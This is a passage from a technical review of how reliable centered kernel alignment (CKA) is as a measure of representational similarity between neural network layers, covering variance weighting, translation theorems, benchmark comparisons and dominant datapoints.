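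Suppose each of two models has a layer with 1,000 independent features, one with variance 100 and the other 999 with variance 1. The strong feature is the same in both models, and nothing else is. It holds $100/1{,}099$ of the variance, or about 9 percent. But CKA is

$$\frac{100\times100}{100^2+999}\approx0.91$$

If we first scale every feature to equal variance, the score drops to $1/1{,}000$. If the models instead share the 999 weak features and differ only in the strong one, the same scaling raises the score.

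| What the models share | Share of variance | CKA, raw features | CKA, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| the strong feature only | 9% | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| the 999 weak features only | 91% | 0.09 | 0.999 |

These figures assume enough inputs that unrelated features show no correlation by chance. Standardizing the features could change which of two models a researcher finds more similar to a third.

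CKA works with squared eigenvalues, and in this layer one direction accounts for 91 percent of their sum. The participation ratio does not reveal this. It is about 110, which reflects that the variance is spread over many directions.

The shared feature can matter even when its variance is below 100. Suppose two representations each have $d$ features, one with variance $v$ and the rest with variance 1. If they share only the high-variance feature, their CKA is $v^2/(v^2+d-1)$, which reaches one half when $v$ is about $\sqrt d$. In a layer with 4,096 features, that is a variance of 64, or 1.5 percent of the total variance.

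In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), Cloos, Li and colleagues observed this weighting in neural data. They gradually adjusted an artificial dataset to raise its CKA with a set of neural recordings, and tracked when it captured each principal component of the recordings. It captured the strongest component first, while the score was still low. They also ran the procedure with angular Procrustes similarity, which measures how well two representations match after the best rotation. At the same score, the data optimized for CKA had captured fewer of the weak components than the data optimized for angular Procrustes. A moderately high CKA may therefore reflect a match on only the few strongest components.

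### Moving some of the inputs far away

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far CKA can fall when a layer changes in a very simple way. Take a centered layer $X$ and make a copy of it. In the copy, move some of the inputs by a distance $c$, all in the same direction $v$, and leave the rest where they are. Let $f$ be the fraction of inputs left in place and $m$ the mean of their activation vectors. As $c$ grows without limit, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

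$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

Davari and colleagues prove this by expanding the sums separately for pairs of moved inputs, pairs of unmoved inputs and mixed pairs. There is also a shorter route. After centering, the copy is $X+c\,zv^\top$, where the vector $z$ has the entry $f$ for each moved input and $-(1-f)$ for each unmoved one. Its Gram matrix contains the term $c^2zz^\top$, and all other terms grow no faster than $c$. For large $c$ we can ignore them, so that

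$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{z^\top Kz}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

Each of the three quantities is easy to find.

- $\lVert z\rVert^2=nf(1-f)$, by adding up the squared entries.
- $z^\top Kz=\lVert X^\top z\rVert^2=n^2f^2\lVert m\rVert^2$. Because $X$ is centered, the moved inputs sum to minus the sum of the unmoved ones, which is $nfm$.
- $\lVert K\rVert_F=n\cdot\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, from the definition of the participation ratio.

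Substituting them gives the theorem.

The factor $f/(1-f)$ depends only on the fraction of inputs that stay in place. It equals 1 when half of them do and is close to 0 when few do. The second factor compares the unmoved group's distance from the overall mean with the typical length of an activation vector. The product of these two factors is the share of the original variance that lies between the moved and unmoved groups. The last factor, the square root of the participation ratio, raises the limit for layers whose variance is spread over many directions.

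After centering, moving one group of inputs has the same effect as moving all the others the same distance in the opposite direction. Davari and colleagues use this to extend the theorem to any value of $f$.

For a randomly chosen group of any size, the limit averages $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}/(n-1)$. For the reference layer (100 inputs, average squared length 1, participation ratio 25), the average is about 0.05. With 10,000 inputs and the same participation ratio, it is 0.0005.

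The limit can also be well above zero. Suppose a classifier has collapsed each of ten equally common classes to a single point, with all the points equally far apart. If we move one class, the share of variance between the groups is 1/9, the participation ratio is 9, and CKA can't fall below 1/3.

Davari and colleagues argue that the limit will usually be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. But shrinking all activations equally doesn't change the ratio in the formula. The limit is small because the two groups have nearly the same mean to begin with.

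### The network may not notice

A large translation along $v$ doesn't change what the network does if the next layer's weights are all perpendicular to $v$, because the next layer's output stays the same.

Davari and colleagues also consider a linear classifier that separates the moved inputs from the unmoved ones. The classifier decides by the dot product of each activation vector with a fixed vector $w$. If we choose $v$ perpendicular to $w$, then

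$$\langle w,\,x+cv\rangle=\langle w,x\rangle$$

and every input stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it. One classifier then works equally well on both versions of the layer, with the same margins, however far CKA falls.

This shows that networks can behave identically despite low CKA, but not that trained networks differ in this way. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications, and say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general.

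The theorem also covers only the linear kernel. Davari and colleagues suggest extending it by finding changes to the activations that act as translations in another kernel's implicit space. The RBF kernel limits this approach. Every input's similarity to itself is 1, so all inputs have length 1 in the implicit space and none can move arbitrarily far. An input far from all the others has a similarity of nearly 0 to each of them, and moving it farther changes almost nothing.

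### How far one input has to move

The theorem describes what happens at an infinite distance. For a single input, we can also work out what happens on the way.

Let $A=\lVert K\rVert_F$ be the norm of the centered Gram matrix, and let $a$ be the squared length of the input we are going to move. Move it by $c$ in a new direction, one along which no input varied before. This adds $c^2zz^\top$ to the Gram matrix and nothing else. The overlap with the original matrix rises from $A^2$ to $A^2+c^2a$. The squared norm of the new matrix is about $A^2+2c^2a+c^4$, if we ignore corrections of order $1/n$. So

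$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{A^2+c^2a}{A\sqrt{A^2+2c^2a+c^4}}$$

The score starts to drop substantially when $c^4$ is comparable to $A^2$, or when the distance $c$ is close to $\sqrt{A}$. If the average squared length is 1, then $A=n/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\mathrm{PR}$ is the participation ratio. With a participation ratio of 25, that distance is about 4.5 typical lengths for 100 inputs and about 45 for 10,000 inputs.

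| Distance moved, in typical lengths | CKA, 100 inputs | CKA, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 45 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| no limit | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

More data gives some protection, but 100 times as many inputs raise the critical distance only tenfold. With 10,000 inputs, the moved input must be about 45 times as long as the others to reach that distance, which would be very unusual. At the critical distance, the moved input adds $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ of the layer's original variance, which is 20 percent here, regardless of the number of inputs. One input among 10,000 can then ruin the score because it holds about a sixth of all the variance.

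The same calculation implies that layers with more evenly spread variance are easier to disturb. With a participation ratio of 100, an outlier has to add only 10 percent to the total variance.

### A shared outlier makes unrelated layers look alike

An outlier can also push the score up. Two unrelated layers that each have the reference layer's statistics still overlap, because with only 100 inputs some correlation arises by chance. This overlap averages $100\times100/99\approx101$, and dividing by 400 gives a CKA of about 0.25.

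Now pick one input and move it in both layers, in a new direction each time, with $c^2=60$. This makes it almost eight times as long as a typical input. The overlap gains $c^4=3{,}600$ from the outlier in one layer meeting the outlier in the other, and another 120 from each outlier meeting the original activations of the other layer. Each layer's squared norm gains the same amount. The score becomes

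$$\frac{101+120+3{,}600}{400+120+3{,}600}\approx0.93$$

The layers still represent the other 99 inputs differently. They share only a very strong response to the same input, perhaps because it is a blank image or a damaged file.

The effect of an outlier depends heavily on the estimator. Moving one input far out in a direction of its own changes just one entry of the uncentered Gram matrix, the input's similarity to itself. The debiased estimator leaves out these diagonal entries, so it would give a score near 0 both before and after the move. It no longer protects against outliers when two of them lie in the same direction, because their similarity to each other is also large and is off the diagonal. Trained networks can have such groups of extreme inputs, known as dominant datapoints.

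### The same function with a low score

Translations can lower CKA without changing what a network computes. Work from 2025 and 2026 describes several other ways to do this, none of which requires an unusual input.

The simplest way to make one direction large is to rescale a neuron. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's output stays the same, but the neuron's variance becomes 100 times as large. Suppose we make two copies of a layer of 1,000 independent neurons with variance 1, then rescale one neuron in the first copy and a different neuron in the second. The network computes the same function with either copy, but the CKA between them is 0.11.

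Duplication works even when rescaling is impossible. *Contravariance Theory* gives an example with two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has $M$ copies of the first feature and a single copy of the second, while the other network has the reverse. Each network splits the outgoing weight of the repeated feature among its copies, so both compute the same function. Their CKA is

$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

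which is 0.6 for three copies, 0.2 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. A linear map still converts either layer into the other exactly.

Activity irrelevant to the task can also decide the score. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from an earlier network by penalizing similarity to it. They decided against using CKA for the penalty because a network could keep the old solution in a few dimensions and lower its CKA score by filling the remaining dimensions with noise.

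Qian and Pehlevan show that if the noise is strong enough and has enough dimensions, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the solution uses. This happens because high-dimensional noise makes all inputs nearly perpendicular to one another, so the Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, much as it does with a very narrow RBF bandwidth. The overlap with the identity depends only on the participation ratio (PR), so the limit is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/n}$. This limit falls as the number of inputs $n$ grows, from 0.5 for the reference layer to 0.05 with 10,000 inputs.

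But it takes a lot of noise to lower CKA this much. With 10,000 inputs, noise with the same total variance as the signal lowers CKA only to 0.999, because the noise is spread thinly over many dimensions. Lowering it to 0.72 takes noise with about 20 times the signal's variance. A network trained to lower its CKA might add that much noise, but an ordinary network is less likely to. Qian and Pehlevan instead penalized how well a linear map from the new network's activations predicts those of the old one. Noise can't lower that measure, because a linear map can still read out the old solution.

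*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) puts these cases into a common framework. It covers networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged. Every such change adds, duplicates or scales hidden-layer features, or undoes one of these operations. An added feature has no effect on the output if its outgoing weights are zero, or if several added neurons cancel one another.

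Such changes can alter the score more in wider networks. Theiss and colleagues measured similarity to a fixed reference by correlating the off-diagonal entries of uncentered Gram matrices, which is a form of RSA. For ReLU networks, the range of scores compatible with one function widens with every added neuron, up to a maximum that is the same for every function. When the number of input dimensions is roughly equal to or greater than the number of inputs, as with 100 images, the range typically runs from almost −1 to almost 1 for any reference. For 100 inputs, a network needs at most 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum to cover that range.

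These numbers do not apply directly to CKA, which can't be negative. But *Contravariance Theory* shows that duplicating and scaling features affect RSA and CKA through the same feature weights, so using these operations to manipulate one score can also manipulate the other.

### What a high score guarantees

Duplication and scaling can lower CKA without changing the function, so a low score is weak evidence that two networks work differently. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a high score is more informative, but only when it is very close to 1. If linear CKA is near enough to 1, one layer can be rotated and uniformly rescaled to lie close to the other, so a linear map can predict one from the other.

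How near is near enough depends on the layer. The proof implies that the share of variance left unexplained is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

where $r$ is at most the combined number of neurons in the two layers. For the 1,000-feature layers from the start of this section, a guarantee that a linear map explains 90 percent of the variance would require a CKA above 0.9997.

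The bound is cautious, but a high CKA can still mislead. If the one shared feature has variance 999 instead of 100, CKA is 0.999 even though half of each layer's variance is still unrelated to the other layer.

### The case for counting variance

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to give strong directions more weight, which all these examples present as a flaw. They did so partly because strong directions shape learning and recur across training runs. If the weak directions in a trained network mostly reflect its random starting point, a score that counts all directions equally mainly measures that randomness. In the 1,000-feature example, the misleading score could then be 0.001 rather than 0.91.

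Their evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. They checked how one network's Gram matrix acted on the other network's principal components. The two networks' matrices acted similarly on the strongest components and differently on the rest. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, the networks shared about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes. If the other 54 dimensions had nothing in common, a score that weighted all dimensions equally could not exceed 0.16, even though the networks shared all the dimensions that distinguish the classes.

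Kornblith and colleagues also point out that distances between activation vectors, which depend mainly on the strong components, have proved useful. Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, uses these distances, as do training methods that score an image by how close its activations are to a target image's.

Theiss and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the same view. It concerns the networks that compute a given function with the smallest sum of squared weights. A ReLU neuron with incoming weights of length $p$ and outgoing weights of length $q$ adds $p^2+q^2$ to this sum, and its effect on the output depends on the product $pq$. For a fixed product, $p^2+q^2$ is smallest when $p=q$, which makes $p^2=pq$. Since $p^2$ is also the weight of the neuron's feature in the Gram matrix, each feature counts in proportion to what it contributes to the function.

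Minimizing the norm also removes the freedom to duplicate and add features. Copies have to share the original feature's contribution, so together they carry the same weight as a single neuron would. Features that contribute nothing are eliminated because they increase the norm. Under some further conditions, all minimum-norm networks for a function have the same Gram matrix whatever their width, so any two of them would have a CKA of 1.

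Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had found the same contrast in two-layer linear networks. In general, such networks can solve a task with almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues built one whose hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant, although the task was to place items in a hierarchy. Minimum-norm solutions, however, have a unique Gram matrix determined by the training data. Among the practical demands they examined, robustness to noise in the weights forces a network toward such a solution, but good generalization and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

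It is less clear how closely real networks follow this ideal. Weight decay pushes them toward it by penalizing the sum of squared weights, but training may not reach the minimum. The proofs also cover only networks with a single hidden layer, though they still help clarify the disagreement. Davari and colleagues' translations move inputs in a direction that need not affect the next layer, and a minimum-norm network would have no such direction. CKA should give a strong component a large weight if the component affects the output in proportion to its variance. But if deleting the component doesn't change the output, a score that depends on it is weak evidence of what the network computes.

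## Controlled tests in which the right answer is known

A researcher can test a similarity score by first deciding which representations should count as similar, then checking which settings of the score produce matching results. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set up such a test. In grounding by design, the researcher creates representations whose similarity is known, for example by altering a copy of a layer in a known way. In grounding by prediction, the researcher measures how differently two models behave and expects the score to reflect that difference. CKA has done very well in some of these tests and badly in others, often because the researchers had different ideas of what should count as similar.

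### Finding the matching layer

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if the two layers had the same position. Random guessing among the nine layers would be correct about 11 percent of the time.

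Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 percent of the time. RBF CKA matched this at σ = 0.8 and was nearly as accurate at σ = 0.4 (99.1 percent), but fell to 80.6 percent at σ = 0.2. Accuracy was 45.4 percent for linear regression and between 1.4 and 15.1 percent for methods based on canonical correlation. Linear HSIC, which lacks CKA's correction for the size of the activations, was 22.2 percent accurate.

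This result did a lot to make the linear kernel standard. When Davari and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, they knew of only two published works that had used CKA with a nonlinear kernel. But the test only checks which of nine scores is highest, and two kernels can give very different scores with the same one highest. Linear CKA was also nearly perfect, so the test could hardly have shown that another kernel was better.

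Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer translation models, and this time the kernel mattered. Each model's encoder has 12 sublayers of the same width. Each sublayer performs four operations in turn, and the activations can be read after any of them. The table shows how often each score identified the right sublayer, in percent.

| Score | After normalization | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual addition |
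|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Canonical correlation (mean square) | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |

After the residual addition, which adds the sublayer's input back to its output, RBF CKA at σ = 0.4 was right 98.1 percent of the time and linear CKA 73.6 percent. Canonical correlation, which had failed on the convolutional networks, beat linear CKA at three of the four positions. A researcher who started with Transformers could reasonably have recommended a different measure.

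The first two columns also show the effect of feature scaling on its own. Between these two positions, the network multiplies each neuron by a learned constant. This raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6 to 95.6 percent, while canonical correlation, which ignores such rescaling, stayed at 87.8 percent. The learned scales evidently help identify the layer, which supports Kornblith and colleagues' view that scale carries information. Standardizing every neuron would erase the difference between the two positions.

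### Deleting what a classifier needs

Matching layers tests whether a score can identify corresponding layers, but not whether it changes when a layer is damaged. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), using a version of the language model BERT with 768 neurons per layer. They deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the weakest, and compared what was left with the original.

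To measure the damage from the deletions, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from the layer's activations whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe was right 80 percent of the time on the intact last layer, compared with 50 percent by chance. They counted a deletion as detected once the damaged layer was farther from the original than the same layer of a network trained from a different random seed was.

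| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Linear CKA didn't react until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. The reason is that variance counts twice. If the $m$ strongest components remain, the overlap between the damaged layer and the original is the sum of their squared eigenvalues, and the score works out to

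$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le m}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

The corresponding Procrustes similarity (the cosine after the best rotation) has the same form but uses the eigenvalues instead of their squares. In the 1,000-feature layer from the previous section, one feature has variance 100 and the others have variance 1. Deleting all the weak features lowers CKA only to 0.95, but it lowers the Procrustes similarity to 0.30.

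The detection thresholds need careful interpretation because each measure has its own, and the threshold is high for a measure that shows large differences between random seeds. Still, the deletions had removed more than half of the probe's advantage over chance by the time CKA detected them.

Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark that doesn't need thresholds. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest task accuracy as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy. A good measure should assign large distances where the gaps are large, so they scored each measure by the rank correlation between the two. The table gives Spearman correlations for the main tests.

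| What varies | Task | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed, BERT | Question-answering probe | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Layer and seed, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and seed, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Layer and seed, image network | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.507 | 0.485 | – |
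| Layer and seed, image network | House-number probe | 0.372 | 0.363 | – |

CKA did best when the representations came from different layers, and worst when components were missing. On images, its lead over Procrustes depends on using Spearman's rank correlation. With Kendall's, Procrustes scores higher on both probes. None of the measures did well on the hardest tests, where both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seed varied. In those tests, the correlations on language tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.24.

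The test with misleading sentence pairs also raises a problem for layer matching. It used 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models performed about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Every measure detected some of this variation using only representations of ordinary sentences. So networks that differ only in their random seed can differ in ways that matter, and a score that shows no difference between them isn't necessarily right.

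Ding and colleagues tested only linear CKA because Kornblith and colleagues had reported similar results for both kernels. Their benchmark therefore shows a weakness of linear CKA, but not whether another kernel would fix it.

### What later benchmarks changed

*ReSi* is a much broader benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Its six tests include some that Ding and colleagues had suggested for future work, such as distinguishing networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones. Klabunde and colleagues ranked linear CKA first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for graph networks. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half, which fits the 2021 results. The best measure for vision was the rarely used Jaccard similarity, which is based on whether each input has the same nearest neighbors in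 both representations.

Klabunde and colleagues did not vary the kernel or preprocessing of any measure, and list this as future work, but their comparison of distance correlation with linear CKA amounts to a change of kernel. Distance correlation is CKA with a kernel built from plain distances, apart from a square root that can't affect rankings. Linear CKA in effect uses squared distances, which gives the largest distances more weight.

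For a BERT model on movie reviews, linear CKA and distance correlation never differed by more than 0.04 on any of the six tests. For an image network, the largest difference was 0.10. But for one graph network, linear CKA scored 0.66 at separating models trained on different amounts of random labels, where 1 means perfect separation, while distance correlation scored 0.43, about the same as most of the 24 measures. Distance correlation did better on the same architecture in a test of whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart (0.99 against 0.89).

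The benchmark also isolates the effect of a preprocessing choice, though for Procrustes rather than CKA. Two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether the analyst first rescales each representation to the same overall size, which would not change CKA. In the random-label test on BERT, Procrustes scored 0.49 with rescaling and 0.86 without it. On a graph network, the correlation with differences in the models' predictions was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it.

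The kernel made little difference in some recent comparisons. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the similarity of two models to how they behave when they interact, and finds consistent trends across linear and RBF kernels, with and without debiasing.

 

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests whether models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another. Its results with linear CKA correlate strongly with those from RBF CKA at σ = 0.4, and even at σ = 0.2 the models' training objective remains the main influence on this consistency. The two kernels can disagree at such narrow bandwidths, so this agreement is stronger evidence that the findings hold across kernels than agreement at σ = 2 would be.

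### Moving two clouds apart

In 2022, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube centered 1.1 units away, so that a flat boundary separates the two clouds. They then moved the second cloud by up to 50 units in a random direction and compared the resulting representation with the original.

Linear CKA soon fell below 0.2, and so did RBF CKA at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, but RBF CKA at σ = 0.2 didn't change at all. Under the subset-translation theorem, the limit for linear CKA is about 0.11. The algebra in the previous section implies that linear CKA falls below 0.2 once the clouds have moved about 11 units, which is less than the typical distance of 13 units between two points in the same cloud.

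This steadiness may be meaningless, in which case it is no reason to prefer a narrow bandwidth. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are about 13 units apart, so at σ = 0.2 the Gram matrix is almost exactly the identity before any points move, as in the narrow-bandwidth limit. If we replaced all 20,000 points with freshly drawn, unrelated ones, the score would still be almost exactly 1. Davari and colleagues also suspect that RBF CKA captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships at this bandwidth, and point to its poor result in the layer-matching test.

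Even the steadiness of the score depends on how the median distance is computed. About half of all pairs lie within a cloud and half lie across the two, so once the clouds are far apart, the median can fall among either the short distances or the long ones. If we count each pair of different points once, the long distances are slightly in the majority, and after a move of 50 units the median is about 50. The bandwidth at σ = 0.2 is then 10 units, which is wide enough to make points in the same cloud look similar, and the score drops to about 0.03. If we also count each point's zero distance to itself, there are exactly as many short distances as long ones, and the result depends on how the software breaks the tie. The flat curve implies that the bandwidth was based on a short distance throughout.

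Davari and colleagues argue that the two versions are similar in several meaningful ways, despite the low CKA scores. Every point keeps its distances to the other points in its cloud, and the clouds remain separate. But after a move of 50 units, about 88 percent of the variance lies along the line between the clouds, where almost none of it lay before. A score meant to describe the overall arrangement of the inputs should reflect that change. The experiment shows that CKA is a poor guide to local structure and separability, which is a problem if a researcher uses it to judge them.

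### Moving a class, or a single image

Davari and colleagues next used real activations from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded its last layer before the output for 10,000 training images. Linear boundaries in this layer classified about 91 percent of the images correctly. They moved the activations of all the images in one class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries, and repeated this for each class.

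Linear CKA quickly dropped to around 0, although one linear classifier could still classify both versions with over 90 percent accuracy. This is a clear failure for a researcher who wants to know whether two layers support the same classification.

Moving a single image also lowered the score, but it had to be moved much farther, as expected from the calculation in the previous section. Davari and colleagues found it worrying that one image among so many could affect the score at all. The practical risk depends on whether trained networks produce activations that extreme.

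They also multiplied the artificial points by random invertible matrices, and linear CKA again fell to 0, even when the matrix entries were small. A matrix whose entries have a nonzero mean stretches the representation strongly along one direction, and CKA gives that direction most of the weight. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score to respond to such stretching, partly because of the problem with very wide layers. Davari and colleagues reply that the last layers of large networks usually have far fewer neurons than the dataset has examples, so one might well want a score that ignores invertible transformations there.

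### Training a network toward a chosen heatmap

The experiments so far altered the activations by hand, but Davari and colleagues also altered them through training. They started with a network that classified 85.9 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and trained it further with a two-part loss. One part kept the network's outputs close to the original outputs, and the other pulled its CKA heatmap toward a target. If validation accuracy fell too far, the procedure automatically gave the heatmap less weight.

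They tried three targets: making the first and last layers similar, making all layers similar, and making all layers different. The table shows the accuracy afterward, in percent.

| Score in the heatmap | First and last alike | All alike | All different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |

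With the linear kernel, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original for every target. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, the networks' average accuracy was between 65.5 and 66.0 percent, compared with 66.0 percent for the original. A network can therefore work normally even if its heatmap shows the first and last layers as similar. Davari and colleagues also trained networks whose heatmaps resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. All five kept an accuracy of at least 85.3 percent.

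Making all layers look different sometimes reduced accuracy substantially. With the RBF kernel at σ = 0.4, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, or about 30 percent more errors. At σ = 0.8, it fell by 1.6 points. A small vision transformer lost 3.5 points on the same target, from 88.7 to 85.2 percent, but no more than 0.4 points on the other two. Davari and colleagues describe the transformer's losses as minimal, which seems generous for the 3.5-point drop. Apparently, these networks could increase similarity between layers with little loss of accuracy, but reducing it sometimes interfered with the task, at least within the 30 epochs of extra training that the convolutional network got.

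Claims about the block structure are just as vulnerable to manipulation. Davari and colleagues took ResNet-34 image networks two, four and five times the usual width and trained each to produce a heatmap like that of the ordinary network. The structures typical of wide networks disappeared, while accuracy changed from 93.9 to 93.3 percent at double width, from 93.7 to 94.1 percent at four times and from 93.7 to 93.2 percent at five times. So a wide network doesn't need the block structure to perform well. The new heatmaps still resembled the target when the researchers computed them on scans of lymph node tissue, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 photographs.

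Davari and colleagues examined the network they had trained to make all layers similar. In its last hidden layer, the representations of a group of images from a single class had moved far away from all the others. Gradient descent had arrived at the manipulation described in the theorem, although nobody had specified it.

### High scores for networks that learned different things

CKA can also be high where one would hope for a low score. Davari and colleagues compared three convolutional networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels, which it could only memorize, and one untrained. In the early layers, the normally trained network had relatively high CKA with both of the others, whether or not the networks shared a random seed. Yet the three networks' filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on these layers showed that the features were not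 equally useful.

A likely explanation is that early-layer activations still closely reflect the pixels. Even random filters tend to give similar activations to images with similar pixels, so all three networks share some of the structure of the data. Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that trained networks resembled untrained ones much less than they resembled each other. Both findings can be true. Comparing scores is still informative, but the size of a single early-layer score is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

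Networks are easier to tell apart by their later layers, at least in vision. In the random-label test in *ReSi*, which uses the last hidden layer, linear CKA separated the groups of image networks perfectly but scored only 0.59 on BERT.

The simplest such test compares representations that have nothing in common. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) does this with independent random numbers. It reports that plain CKA can approach 1 when there are many more neurons than inputs and that debiasing largely removes this similarity, so the choice of estimator alone can reverse the conclusion.

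### Raising the score directly

Cloos and colleagues adjusted random noise to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains. As the similarity score rose, they tracked the artificial data's principal components and how well a linear classifier could read task information from the data.

In one of the five sets of recordings, the monkeys watched colored moving dots and had to attend to either the color or the motion. The classifier was less accurate at identifying which of the two mattered on a given trial from the artificial data than from the recordings, even when the CKA between them was close to 1. The missing information presumably lay in weaker components, which add little to CKA.

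Cloos and colleagues worked out how little. Suppose we replace one principal component of a dataset with noise of equal variance. CKA with the original then falls to about

$$1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of the lost component. Normalized Bures similarity, which is the cosine form of Procrustes, falls in proportion to $\lambda_k$ itself. Both formulas matched the scores that they measured on all five sets of recordings.

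Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many possible tasks. This average can be high even when the readouts disagree on the one task a researcher cares about. That fits the deletion test, where a single sentiment probe lost much of its accuracy before CKA changed.

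Cloos and colleagues found no fixed threshold for a good score in these experiments. For one set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. That score also varied between recordings. With angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for one set and 0.8 for another. When they compared recurrent neural networks with two sets of recordings, which networks scored as more brain-like depended on the measure.

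They also optimized two scores at once to find out which combinations are possible. On the color-and-motion recordings, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a much lower Procrustes score. Reporting only a high CKA is therefore a weaker claim than reporting a high Procrustes score.

### How often such changes arise

Retraining a network to produce a chosen CKA heatmap shows that a network can have that heatmap and still work. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a heatmap, because ordinary training doesn't optimize CKA. The same limit applies to noise optimized to resemble brain activity. Cloos and colleagues add that their results partly reflect the optimization method, which may find some solutions more easily than others.

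Davari and colleagues concede this limit, and are most concerned about models whose training the researcher didn't control, such as downloaded pretrained models. Ding and colleagues warn that they covered only a few model variations and behaviors. Klabunde and colleagues point out that even the answer built into a carefully designed test can be wrong, since two models that behave identically may still work differently inside.

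The block structure in the heatmaps of large networks comes from a few dominant datapoints. Davari and colleagues consider it a naturally occurring example of a group of inputs that has moved away from the rest.

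## Trained networks in which a few inputs or dimensions set the score

A few extreme inputs or neurons can determine the CKA score even in networks that were not designed to manipulate it. In large image networks, photographs with a particular background color can make many consecutive layers look nearly identical. In language models, about 1 percent of the neurons can have a similar effect, and the first token of each text probably can too.

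### The block structure in large image networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith first described the block structure in 2020, in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers. ResNets are convolutional networks with residual connections, each of which adds the input of a few layers back to their output. The deepest network had 164 layers and the widest had ten times the usual width.

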